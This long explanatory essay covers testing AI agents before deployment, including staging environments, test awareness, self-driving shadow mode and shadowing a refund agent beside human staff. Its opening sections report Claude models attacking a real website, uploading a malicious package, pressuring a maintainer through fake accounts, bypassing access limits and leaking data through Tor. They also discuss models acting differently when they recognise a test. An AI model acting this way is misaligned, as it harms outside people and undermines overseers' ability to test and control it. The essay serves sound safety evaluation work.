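A staging environment is harmless only as long as it is cut off from real systems, and in 2026 several tests of advanced models were not. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), this happened because Anthropic and a testing partner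 had misunderstood each other about the connection. The transcripts were scanned after the event, so the leaks were themselves delayed errors.

In AISI's July test, models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did for such tests, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst of them, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that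 AISI's security team first noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network, and that AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder actions, which are closer to what an office agent might do. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal.

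AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default, and has improved its security, sandboxing and monitoring. It says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that monitors for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags an action, it blocks it before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a scan of old transcripts, the classifier can stop a leak while it is happening.

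Telling an agent that it is in a simulation does not replace sealing the environment, and may make a leak worse. During the July test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often defended this view with bad reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file.

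But the mistaken belief can't fully explain the attacks. The researchers edited the summary from which Mythos 5 resumed its work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet even with 16 additions, it attacked in every sample when it resumed the task. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. Asking an agent what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for running it.

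Anthropic considers the conduct in its own cybersecurity incidents unlikely in ordinary use because an agent such as the refund agent has no instruction to attack anything. The shop is more likely to have an accidental leak, such as a staging agent emailing 200 apologies to real customers because somebody forgot to replace their addresses. The same block on outgoing traffic would stop these emails.

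### When the model recognises the test

Sealing a test makes it less realistic, because an agent that can't reach the web has one more clue that its surroundings are artificial. Other clues are hard to remove. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that, despite its initial countermeasures, an open-source agent called OpenClaw had identified the institute by name from inside a sandbox, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

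Recognising a test matters if the agent then behaves differently. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Agentic misalignment*, Claude had to judge whether it was in a test before acting, and it misbehaved less when it said it was. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports more recent figures from Anthropic's examination of its models' internal activity during safety audits. Awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

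AISI's experiments have the same problem. Opus 5.5 behaved much better than earlier Claude models, but Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from its greater awareness that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the newer models' better behaviour comes from training and how much from recognising the test.

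Some evidence points the other way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents in OpenAI's safety tests with agents in real use, looking at similar decisions they made when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it.

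The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. In AISI's experiments, models that correctly suspected a test of their alignment generally didn't attack. A model that mistakes the same situation for a test of hacking skill may attack more energetically than it would in real work. An agent that recognizes a test can therefore behave better or worse in staging than it would in production, depending on what it thinks is being tested. The refund agent, for example, might take a batch of only angry customers with weak claims as a test of firmness and refuse refunds it would normally grant.

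Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real, partly because some models say the same thing in live use. A clean result loses more value than a bad one when the agent can recognise the test. Suppose the shop thinks there is a one in five chance that its agent sometimes splits a large refund in two to stay under an approval limit. If staging would expose the habit nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2% (0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8)). If the agent recognises the test so often that staging would expose the habit only half the time, a clean result lowers it only to about 11%.

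Running the test more times helps when the agent recognizes it as a test in some runs but not others. It helps much less when the clue is part of the environment, such as a payment history that begins this morning, because the agent sees that clue in every run. Recognizing the test probably has less effect on the double refund, because that error comes from misreading a timeout, which an agent can do just as easily when it knows it is in a test.

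The shop can remove the obvious clues by giving the copy a few years of history, plausible prices and server names that don't include the word "staging". It can then show a second model a mix of staging and live transcripts and ask which are which. If that model can tell them apart, the agent under test may be able to as well. The shop can directly measure the gap between the agent's live and staging behavior only after the agent has done some real work, by comparing how often it splits refunds in similar cases in each setting. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has started to track this gap for its own tests.

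## Shadow mode in the development of self-driving cars

A staging environment for a self-driving car might lack conditions such as a mattress on the motorway or a traffic light hidden behind a lorry. A collision also takes effect the instant it happens, so engineers can't hold it back. Companies that develop self-driving software therefore want to know how it would handle real roads before it steers on them. Shadow mode, which Tesla has made famous, is one way to find out. Researchers have also measured how well the choices that a driving system makes but doesn't carry out predict what it does once it has control.

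### How a car records what it would have done

In shadow mode, a person drives the car while the software under test receives the same camera images and speed readings as it would if it were in control. Several times a second, the software works out what is around the car, predicts where other road users will go and plans a path for the next few seconds. It logs this plan instead of sending it to the actuators, the parts that steer, accelerate and brake.

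Driving software in shadow mode can be physically separated from the car's actuators. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car with a "ghost mode", in which engineers can run driving software with the sensors and computers on but electronically disconnected from the actuators.

A car can't keep everything it records. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated car whose three cameras each take ten images a second, which adds up to 108,000 images an hour. One solution is a ring buffer, a memory that keeps the latest stretch of driving and overwrites the rest. When a preset rule detects something of interest, the car saves the seconds before and after it as a clip and later sends the clip to the company. Engineers call such a rule a trigger, but "recording trigger" is clearer here because "trigger" also means the condition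 that brings out a hidden error.

The best-known recording trigger compares the software's plan with the driver's action. If the software would brake hard for a plastic bag but the driver drives over it, the difference exceeds a set limit and the car saves the clip. A trigger can also compare the software's prediction with what happened. For example, the software might predict that a van will stay in the next lane, but two seconds later the van pulls in front of the car. Nobody needs to label that clip by hand, because the later images show what the van did.

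Some recording triggers don't depend on what the driver does. In an undated article for the Chinese car site 42HOW, Su describes one that saves a clip when the radar detects an object that the cameras don't. Another saves a clip when the box that the software draws around a vehicle jitters by more than a set amount.

Someone then has to find the cause. Su's example is an unexpected emergency stop. If the software detected an obstacle that wasn't there, the fault is in perception. If it correctly detected a person beside the car but wrongly expected them to cut in, the fault is in prediction. The company corrects the software, often by training it on similar clips, and can then run the new version in shadow mode to check for side effects.

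### Tesla's account of its shadow mode

Tesla announced shadow mode in October 2016, along with new cameras and computers for every car it built. The cars would log when Tesla's Autopilot software would have acted and compare that with what the driver did, according to Teslarati's *Tesla pits human vs. computer while cars operate in ‘Shadow Mode’*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told reporters that the goal was to improve the software until it drove better than people. Teslarati expected the statistics to help persuade regulators, but noted that Tesla had about 220 million miles of Autopilot data, while experts thought proof would take billions of miles.

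In early 2018, Tesla cited billions of miles of driving in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International quoted at length. The company described features that "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls" on hundreds of thousands of customers' cars. Tesla said it compared these features with both Autopilot and human drivers. During the year covered by the letter, Tesla had not tested any cars in autonomous mode on California's public roads. It therefore had no disengagements (occasions when a person takes over from the software) to report for outsiders to examine.

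After a hardware change in 2017, Tesla held back automatic emergency braking on new cars, running it only in shadow mode while checking it against real driving. Electrek's *Tesla adds ‘calibration period’ for vehicles with new ‘Autopilot 2.5 hardware’* reports that the company expected the checks to take three to six weeks.

Emergency braking suits shadow mode unusually well. If the software would have braked hard, but the driver didn't and the car hit nothing, braking was almost certainly unnecessary. Electrek points out that such false alarms can be as dangerous as a failure to brake. Real collisions are much rarer, so engineers probably learn more from a few weeks of shadow mode about false alarms than about the crashes the feature is meant to prevent, and owners had to drive without the feature during that time.

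In 2021 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, told a computer vision conference that the company had developed 221 recording triggers, according to a machine translation of Su's article.

Su also collected doubts about shadow mode from Chinese engineers. Drivers make mistakes, and two good drivers may handle the same junction differently, so a difference between the software and the driver doesn't always mean that the software was wrong. Many of the saved clips are therefore useless, but the company still pays to transmit, store and sort them. Shadow mode also misses some faults. If the software loses track of a nearby car for a moment and a later processing step fills the gap, its plan still matches the driver's, so no clip is saved.

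All of these descriptions of Tesla's system come from Tesla. The announcement, the letter and the statement on braking do not report how many faults shadow mode caught or missed, so they show that the company used the method but not how well it worked.

### The evidence Tesla now offers in Europe

Ten years after the announcement, Tesla bases its case to European regulators on cars that the software actually steers. The software, called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, drives while a person watches and remains responsible. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online collection of evidence named after the European rule on exemptions, covers nearly 2 billion miles that FSD drove in North America in 2025. Depending on the type of road, FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than people who drove Teslas manually with active safety features.

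Drivers choose when to switch the software on, and they may prefer easy conditions. Tesla acknowledges that its comparison separates types of road but doesn't account for weather, time of day, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation. The figures also measure the software and the driver supervising it together, so no collision is recorded when the driver takes over in time to avoid a crash.

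In Europe, trained operators supervised the software for roughly 1 million miles without a collision that Tesla attributes to it, although the same document also gives the distance as 793,000 miles. European owners who drove their own Teslas had about 0.9 minor collisions per million miles, so software no better than these drivers could easily have produced the same record. Tesla also tested the software more than 230,000 times on fixed routes in six cities, at places such as roundabouts and crossings. The software failed a test if the safety driver had to take over. It passed 99.2% of tests at intersections and 92.9% at stop signs.

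The main outside check comes from RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which approved the system in April 2026 after testing it for more than a year and a half on its own track and on public roads. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, from June, adds that the authority collected its own data and continues to monitor the cars. RDW has reported 24 million kilometres with no relevant incidents, according to *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process* (Alvarez, 2026). This is better evidence than a company's own statistics, but it concerns a supervised system and doesn't show how well shadow mode predicted the results.

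### What the recording can't contain

Shadow mode can't show what would have happened if the software had been driving, however many miles the car covers, because everything the car records follows from what the driver did. If the software would have changed lanes and the driver didn't, the next image comes from the driver's lane, and nobody finds out whether the car behind would have made room.

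Shadow mode hides small errors for the same reason. Suppose that at 50 km/h the software would steer the car half a degree to the right of the lane's direction. If the software were driving, the car would drift sideways by about 12 cm a second. Unless the software corrected itself, the car would be 1.2 metres off course after ten seconds, far enough to cross the line. In shadow mode the driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so every new plan starts from there. The log repeats the same half-degree difference, which is probably too small to trigger a recording, and contains no evidence of whether the software would have corrected the drift.

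Shadow mode is open-loop testing on live input, which means the system's output has no effect on the input it receives next. In closed-loop testing, as *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) explains, the system controls a real or simulated car, so its output affects the input it receives later. Running new software on old recordings is also open-loop testing, and most of the research uses this method because it doesn't require a fleet of cars.

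### How well open-loop tests predict driving

Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 versions of a steering network in CARLA, a driving simulator, varying the training data, the network's depth and other settings. They measured each version's steering error on recordings of an expert driver. Then they tested its driving in the simulator in sets of 25 trips, including in a town and weather that were not in its training data. Among the half of the versions with the lowest steering errors, the correlation between steering error and success in the new town had a strength of only 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

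Two versions had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Its errors in turns were large but too brief to stand out in the average.

Changing how errors were counted raised the correlation to 0.65 at best, while adding images from cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right to the recordings raised it to 0.77. Those images resemble the view from a car that is pointing the wrong way, so they test whether the software can steer back on course. Ordinary shadow-mode recordings contain few such views because a competent driver rarely gets into that position.

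*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that open-loop and closed-loop tests could give opposite results. It compared planners, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner's path matches the human driver's over eight seconds. The closed-loop score measures safety, progress and comfort when the planner controls the car for 15 seconds and the surrounding traffic reacts. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

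| Planner | How it chooses a path | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Follows the lane and keeps a safe distance, by a rule more than 20 years old | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Open | A small network that receives only the centre of the lane and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 rule-based paths and takes the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, with a network that adjusts only the path beyond two seconds | 84 | 92 |
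| Recorded human driver | Repeats the original path | 100 | 80 |

PDM-Open receives no information about other vehicles, yet it matched the human path better than any other planner in the comparison. On most stretches of road, continuing along the lane is a good guess at what a person will do. PDM-Hybrid doubled the open-loop score of PDM-Closed without driving any better, because the simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan. Even the human driver's own path scored 94 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements but only 80 when they reacted. Rule-based planners did well both when the traffic replayed its real movements and when it followed the IDM rule, which may make it easier for them to predict.

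Newer open-loop tests predict driving performance better than distance from the human path does. One of them, NAVSIM, follows a planned path through recorded traffic for four seconds and scores collisions, progress and other aspects of driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop results with those from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 simulated routes. Distance from the human path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the Bench2Drive driving score across seven planners. A negative correlation is expected, since a smaller distance should mean better driving, but one this weak could easily be chance with so few planners. The NAVSIM score had a correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across eight planners.

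One exception was SafeDrive, which was the best of the eight at avoiding collisions in the open-loop test and came third overall, but came fifth in the closed-loop test because it lost points for driving too slowly. Wang and colleagues suggest that small delays compound. A slightly slow planner might lose about 2% in a four-second test, but on a full route it misses a green light, falls behind while it waits, and may run out of time. Eight planners are a small sample, and they differ in sensors and training data as well as methods.

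Studies comparing versions of a single planner give mixed results on whether open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving. *iPad* (2025) examined 20 saved stages of one planner's training. The overall open-loop score rose with closed-loop performance, but stages with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse, perhaps because recorded traffic can't react. The robotaxi company Waymo found a regular relation between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of designs, but Wang and colleagues say it does not hold between families. Shadow mode is therefore probably better for judging whether a new version improves on the last than whether either is fit to drive. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends combining at least one test on real recordings with one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts.

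### Simulating onward from the point of difference

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt proposed Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO), a method for recovering some of what shadow mode leaves out. It is described in Wachenfeld's dissertation, *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* (2017), and in a chapter by Junietz, Wachenfeld and colleagues, *Gaining Knowledge on Automated Driving’s Safety* (2019). Wang (2021) developed the method further in another Darmstadt thesis, *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, and tried it in simulations and on real roads.

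As in ordinary shadow mode, a person or an older system drives the real car. The software under test drives a virtual car in a virtual world that receives the real car's sensor data. If the software brakes, the virtual car drops behind the real one. From then on, the virtual car has its own position and speed, and the software has to deal with the consequences of having braked.

The sensors are still on the real car, though. If the virtual car is ten metres behind the real one, a cyclist whom the real car detects 20 metres ahead has to appear 30 metres ahead of the virtual car. The program can recalculate such distances, but it can't supply what the real car's sensors never detected. It also has to estimate how the driver behind would have reacted to the virtual car.

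These guesses become less reliable as the two cars move apart, so each virtual car has a limited lifetime, after which the program creates a new one. The lifetime and the interval between new virtual cars are two key settings in Wang's thesis. With the half-degree steering error, the virtual car would drift only 36 cm in a three-second lifetime, which might pass for normal driving. In ten seconds it would cross the line, but by then the surrounding traffic might no longer resemble anything that could have happened.

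The thesis also develops an index of how dangerous the virtual situation has become, which helps decide which moments to record. This improves on comparing the software's decisions with the driver's, because the size of the difference is not a reliable sign of danger.

### Widening real exposure in steps

The software eventually has to drive the cars, but Wachenfeld argues that a company can't afford to prove statistically that they are safe before many of them are in use, because accidents are too rare. The dissertation proposes limiting how much people use the cars at first, then adjusting the limit as data come in from that use. Passengers want to know the lowest level of safety they might be exposed to, while society wants to keep the total number of accidents below an agreed figure. Limiting use helps keep the total down even when the cars' safety is uncertain.

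Robotaxi companies, whose cars carry passengers without a driver, expand in a similar way. Waymo typically starts in a new city with trained employees behind the wheel. It then removes them and gives rides to its own staff before opening the service to the public and expanding it area by area. In April 2026 it was preparing a driverless service in London, Electrek (2026) reported.

Some faults appear only after such an expansion. Waymo had carried passengers without a driver in Phoenix for years before it opened in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. That autumn, its cars in both cities illegally passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing to let children on or off. Using cameras on its buses, Austin's school district had counted about 20 cases by early December, several of them after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. Waymo then announced a recall of the software.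 The cars hit nobody, so checking only for collisions would have missed the violations.

### What driving has that much agent work lacks

A car in shadow mode always has a driver, who handles the same road at the same moment as the software plans. The driver would be driving anyway, so comparing the two takes almost no extra work. An AI agent has this advantage only where people still do the work themselves. The refund agent can be compared with the shop's staff as long as they handle the requests. But if a programming agent writes a tool that nobody else was going to write, there is no human work to compare it with unless the company pays someone to write the tool as well.

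The outcome on the road also usually arrives within seconds, while the cameras are still recording whether the van pulls in or stays where it is. The school buses are an exception, but even there the offence was visible at once to a camera in the right place. In office work, nobody can tell in the first half minute whether a customer's plausible story was a lie or whether a colleague will rely on a false note, because the evidence may not exist yet. To judge those decisions, an operator has to keep the record open for weeks and know which later event to compare it with.

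## Running an agent in shadow mode beside the people or system it would replace

While the shop's staff still answer refund requests, the shop can run the agent in shadow mode beside them. This is open-loop testing, like Tesla's shadow mode, but disconnecting an agent takes more care than disconnecting driving software from a car's steering, because the agent works through many separate tools and even some lookup tools have side effects.

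### Setting up the run

Suppose the staff handle all 10,000 daily requests, and the shop picks 1,000 at random for the agent to shadow. When one of these arrives, a small program sends it to both the staff and the agent. As in a staging replay, the agent has to see the shop's records as they were when the request arrived, so the shop should either run the agent immediately or save a snapshot of the order with each request.

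The staff shouldn't see the agent's answers. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital trial in which radiologists couldn't see an AI system's findings. This removed the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion. In *Trace2Policy* (2026), a deployed agent provides reference answers while human auditors still review every case. This produces human judgements without extra work, but if the auditors read the agent's answer first, a high agreement rate may partly reflect deference to the agent.

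The shop puts a second program between the agent and its tools that lets reads through and blocks every call that would change something. It logs the intended action in full and returns the reply a stand-in tool would give, so the agent carries on as if the payment had gone through. It should also block any call it doesn't recognise. The agent's credentials should permit only reading, so that a mistake in this program can't cause a payment.

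Some reads need blocking too. For example, opening a customer's message may mark it as read and cause an employee to skip it. The program should also send outside queries only to approved destinations.

Google warns that copied traffic doesn't adequately identify risk in systems that keep state, because the copies can affect systems that seem independent. In its example, the live and test systems share a cache, a store of recently used data. Each finds data the other has already loaded, so the test system looks faster than it would be alone. The shop would have this problem if its order database answered the agent quickly only because an employee had just opened the same order.

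For each request, the log should contain the payment, email text and record edit the agent intended, what it read, which version of the model and prompt it used, and how long it took. Slow responses are easy to overlook in shadow mode because nobody is waiting for the agent. *shadow mode ai feature rollouts*, an undated post on a personal blog, points out that a model can look accurate in shadow mode and still be too slow for its users.

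The shop then keeps the log until the outcomes are known, at least until the bookkeeper's month-end check and preferably until customers can no longer dispute a payment. The same blog post advises keeping shadow logs only briefly because they contain copies of private messages. The shop can therefore delete the copied messages after a few weeks and keep the order number, decision and amount for several months.

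### Judging the differences

The comparison should cover results and ignore harmless variations, such as whether the agent looked up the customer before the order. If the agent and the staff differ on 70 of the day's 1,000 requests, a supervisor who spends three minutes on each can judge all 70 in three and a half hours. The supervisor should see the two decisions without knowing which is the agent's.

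When the agent and the employee decide differently, sometimes one of them is wrong, and sometimes either decision would do. They also differ when the employee knows something that isn't in the records. For example, an employee who has heard that the warehouse packed a batch of mugs badly last week will refund a broken mug immediately, while the agent asks for a photograph. The remedy is to record the packing problem where the agent can read it. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which sets out a 90-day plan for a company's first agent, calls shadow mode "the most important discipline" and lists missing data and employees' hidden correction work among the things it reveals.

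The agreement rate also depends on how consistent the incumbent is. In *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, Wang (2026) tested a replacement for the model in an agent that helps home-care agencies fill shifts. The agent decides whether to ask each carer to take a shift. The test replayed recorded cases instead of running live, but the comparison works the same way. The new model, a small one trained on the old model's decisions, matched the recorded decision in 91.3% of 880 cases. When Wang reran the old model on 150 of its recorded prompts, it matched its earlier answers only 72.7% of the time.

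The shop can measure its staff's consistency by having two employees separately handle the same 200 old requests. If they agree on 180 of them, or 90%, requiring the agent to agree with the staff 98% of the time makes little sense.

### Errors the incumbent shares

If the agent and an employee make the same mistake, the comparison records an agreement. Wang's results give a rough idea of how many errors can be missed this way. A professional scheduler, who didn't know which model had made which decision, judged all 77 differences and a sample of 115 agreements. The scheduler preferred the new model's decision in 48 of the differences and the old model's in 29.

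Wang estimates the new model's accuracy over all 880 cases at 88.8%, which means about 99 errors. Only 29 of these appeared as differences between the two models. The other 70, about seven in ten, must be in cases where the models agreed, so the comparison could not reveal them. The old model's accuracy of 86.6% leads to the same number, since it implies 118 errors, of which 48 appeared as differences.

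The figure of 70 is an estimate based on a modest sample and one person's judgement. The new model had also learned from the old one's decisions, which makes shared errors more likely than between an agent and human staff. But staff and agents can also make the same errors, because they rely on the same information. If the shop's policy page gives the wrong deadline for sale items, both will refuse valid claims. Comparing their decisions is especially likely to miss delayed errors, because an error that nobody has found in the staff's work won't stand out in the agent's.

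That is why someone also has to check a sample of the agreements. If the supervisor checks 100 of the 930 and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or 28 shared errors a day. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain no errors about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If ten days of checks, or 1,000 agreements, turned up no errors, the highest plausible rate would fall to about 0.3%.

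The supervisor may have the same blind spot as the staff, so the shop should also include some requests whose right answer it already knows, such as old claims that later proved dishonest. It can send these to the agent alone, without any customer noticing.

### After the first different step

Wang's agent makes a single decision per case, but most agents take several steps, and each step affects the next. In the broken mug case, the agent asks for a photograph, but the customer never receives the question. In the next real message, the customer says thank you for a refund that the agent hasn't given, so from then on the agent is working from a history that didn't happen.

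If each step of a run independently matches the incumbent's with probability p, the probability that the run still follows the incumbent's path after n steps is pⁿ.

| Chance that a step matches | Still on the shared path after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 74% |

For many of today's agents this is a moderate problem. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found that 68% of the deployed agents they studied take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. If each step has a 95% chance of matching what the existing person or system does, at least 60% of such runs would reach the intervention without diverging. An agent that works through 30 steps alone would diverge in about four runs out of five.

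Real differences probably cluster in difficult cases, so more runs would stay on the path than the table suggests. But those runs would be mostly the easy ones, so a shop that used them to judge the agent's thirtieth step would be leaving out customers who caused trouble in the first 29.

The simplest solution is to stop each comparison at the first real difference and judge only that step. The shop could instead show the agent the actual conversation so far and ask for the next step. Every step then gets judged, but the agent always continues from the employee's work, so its own earlier mistakes don't affect later steps. Alternatively, a simulated customer could take over at the point of difference and answer the question about the photograph. The rest of the run is then a staging test that starts from a real conversation.

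### Outcomes of actions nobody took

Keeping the log for weeks helps catch delayed errors only in actions that somebody carried out. Suppose the staff refund 800 of the 1,000 requests and refuse 200. The agent would have refused 40 of the 800 and refunded 30 of the 200, which gives the 70 differences.

Six weeks later, the shop discovers that 10 of the 40 refunds went to people who had lied about a missing parcel. The agent would have saved that money. The shop doesn't learn how many of the other 30 customers would have complained or gone elsewhere if the agent had refused them. It learns even less about the 30 claims that the staff refused and the agent would have paid, because both honest and dishonest customers may give up without complaining.

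Medical researchers, who call shadow mode a silent trial, have the same difficulty. *The silent trial* describes a test of a tool that examines ultrasound images for obstructive hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by a blockage. The researchers counted patients as having the condition if they had surgery for it. The decision to operate depended partly on the patient's wishes and the surgeon's judgement, so the researchers were partly scoring the tool against doctors' decisions.

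*AI as an intervention* suggests using a silent trial to measure something that shows early and correlates with the outcome that matters. For example, the shop could check the customer's story against the courier's delivery record, whether or not anyone paid the claim. The same article recommends off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past decisions to estimate what different decisions would have achieved. If some employees pay claims that others refuse, the shop can compare what happened afterwards, but it can't do this for claims that every employee refuses.

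### The decision and the conversation that follows

For the refund agent, shadow mode is a good test of the first decision on each request. It shows whether the agent found the right order, applied the deadline correctly and chose the right amount. People can also check the agent's first email and its note for the customer record for mistakes. Shadow mode can't test the payment itself, so it would miss the double refund.

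Shadow mode can't test the conversation after the agent's decision. A customer whose claim the agent refuses may argue, send a photograph, threaten a bad review or change the story. The agent's replies matter as much as the original refusal, since an agent that correctly refuses a late claim may give in when the customer insists.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. Introducing an agent made service much faster in chats eligible for AI, but didn't improve customers' experience. In chats that human staff still handled entirely, service became slightly faster and customers gave higher ratings. Shadow mode would not have revealed the effects in either group of chats, because it doesn't change the customers' conversations or the staff's workload.

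### What published shadow runs have found

Companies already use shadow mode widely for models that make a single prediction rather than carry on a conversation. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* (2025) reports that shadow mode covers more than 75% of the company's critical online uses, with a plan to reach 100% in the second half of that year. By default, Uber's platform checks mainly for drift, a shift in the overall pattern of a model's predictions. Teams with complicated business rules can choose the share of traffic to shadow and write their own checks.

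The 75% measures how widely Uber uses the method, and the company doesn't report how many faults the method caught. Uber also gives full credit to teams that run their own experiments on business results such as sales, so the 75% may include some tests that affected customers. The company was still extending its safety practices to agents.

A robotics experiment measured more directly what shadow mode adds to a sandbox. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested new versions of the software components that let a robot arm grasp, align and place objects. They planted faults in some versions, then ran the versions in a sandbox and in shadow mode beside the current software. The sandbox accounted for 60% of the detections and shadow mode for the other 40%. The sandbox caught every case of weakened recovery from failure but missed every case of unstable retrying,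 which appeared only under the timing of the shadow run.

The 60–40 split probably won't carry over to other agents, because it depends on which faults the researchers chose to plant and comes from five randomised runs in which even the "live" robot was a simulation. The researchers also calculate that removing the shadow stage would raise the rate of unsafe activations from zero to 6.2%, but they derived that figure from records of the full process.

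Medicine has more trials, though their methods vary. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met its criteria. Nearly all of those reported technical measures of accuracy. Far fewer checked the system's outputs against what was true of the patients in the clinic, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials, which its corresponding author, Lana Tikhomirov, called concerning in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, concludes that silent trials can be a useful step between tests on old data and unrestricted use, but that researchers haven't yet standardised them.

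Published agreement rates for AI agents in shadow mode seem scarce. *Owner-Harm* (2026) gives one for Nous, a system that checks whether other agents' tool calls are safe. Nous ran in shadow mode for more than 11 days beside a rule-based checker and agreed with it on 99.47% of 30,204 calls. A high agreement rate is weak evidence if the old checker rarely blocked calls. If it blocked only 1% of them, a new checker that let everything through would agree with it 99% of the time.

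The 161 differences are more informative. Nous flagged 157 calls that the old rules had allowed, and it wrongly blocked four. However, the reviewer was Nous's developer, who knew Nous's decision in each case and checked only a sample of the 157. The operators then gave Nous the main role and observed no problems afterwards.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a trial of a program that watches an agent's output for signs of fabrication. In its first shadow run, the program raised a false alarm over a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeat. In live use, this alarm would have recurred every day and buried the real ones. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the program raised no alarms in the 26-day trial that followed. This is good evidence that the false alarms had stopped, but it doesn't show that the program would catch a real fabrication.

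### Ending the shadow stage, and going back to it

The shop should decide before the run which results would end it, because after weeks of work almost any agreement rate can look good enough. The developers in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* fixed the length of their trial and the rules for excluding days before they read the data. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, lists the evidence an operator should collect before promoting an agent. This evidence includes the agreement rate, how often people override the agent, how often it declines to decide, and whether its performance is stable across teams and shifts. The standard sets no thresholds, since a suitable level depends on the work.

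For the refund agent, the shop might require 10,000 shadowed requests in which blind judges find the agent wrong no more often than the staff, counting the sampled agreements as well as the differences. It might also require that the agent never try to refund more than an order was worth, and that no new kind of error appear in the last 2,000 requests. Once the shop stops learning anything new from the differences, further shadow running adds little, and most of the remaining faults will appear only when the agent takes real actions.

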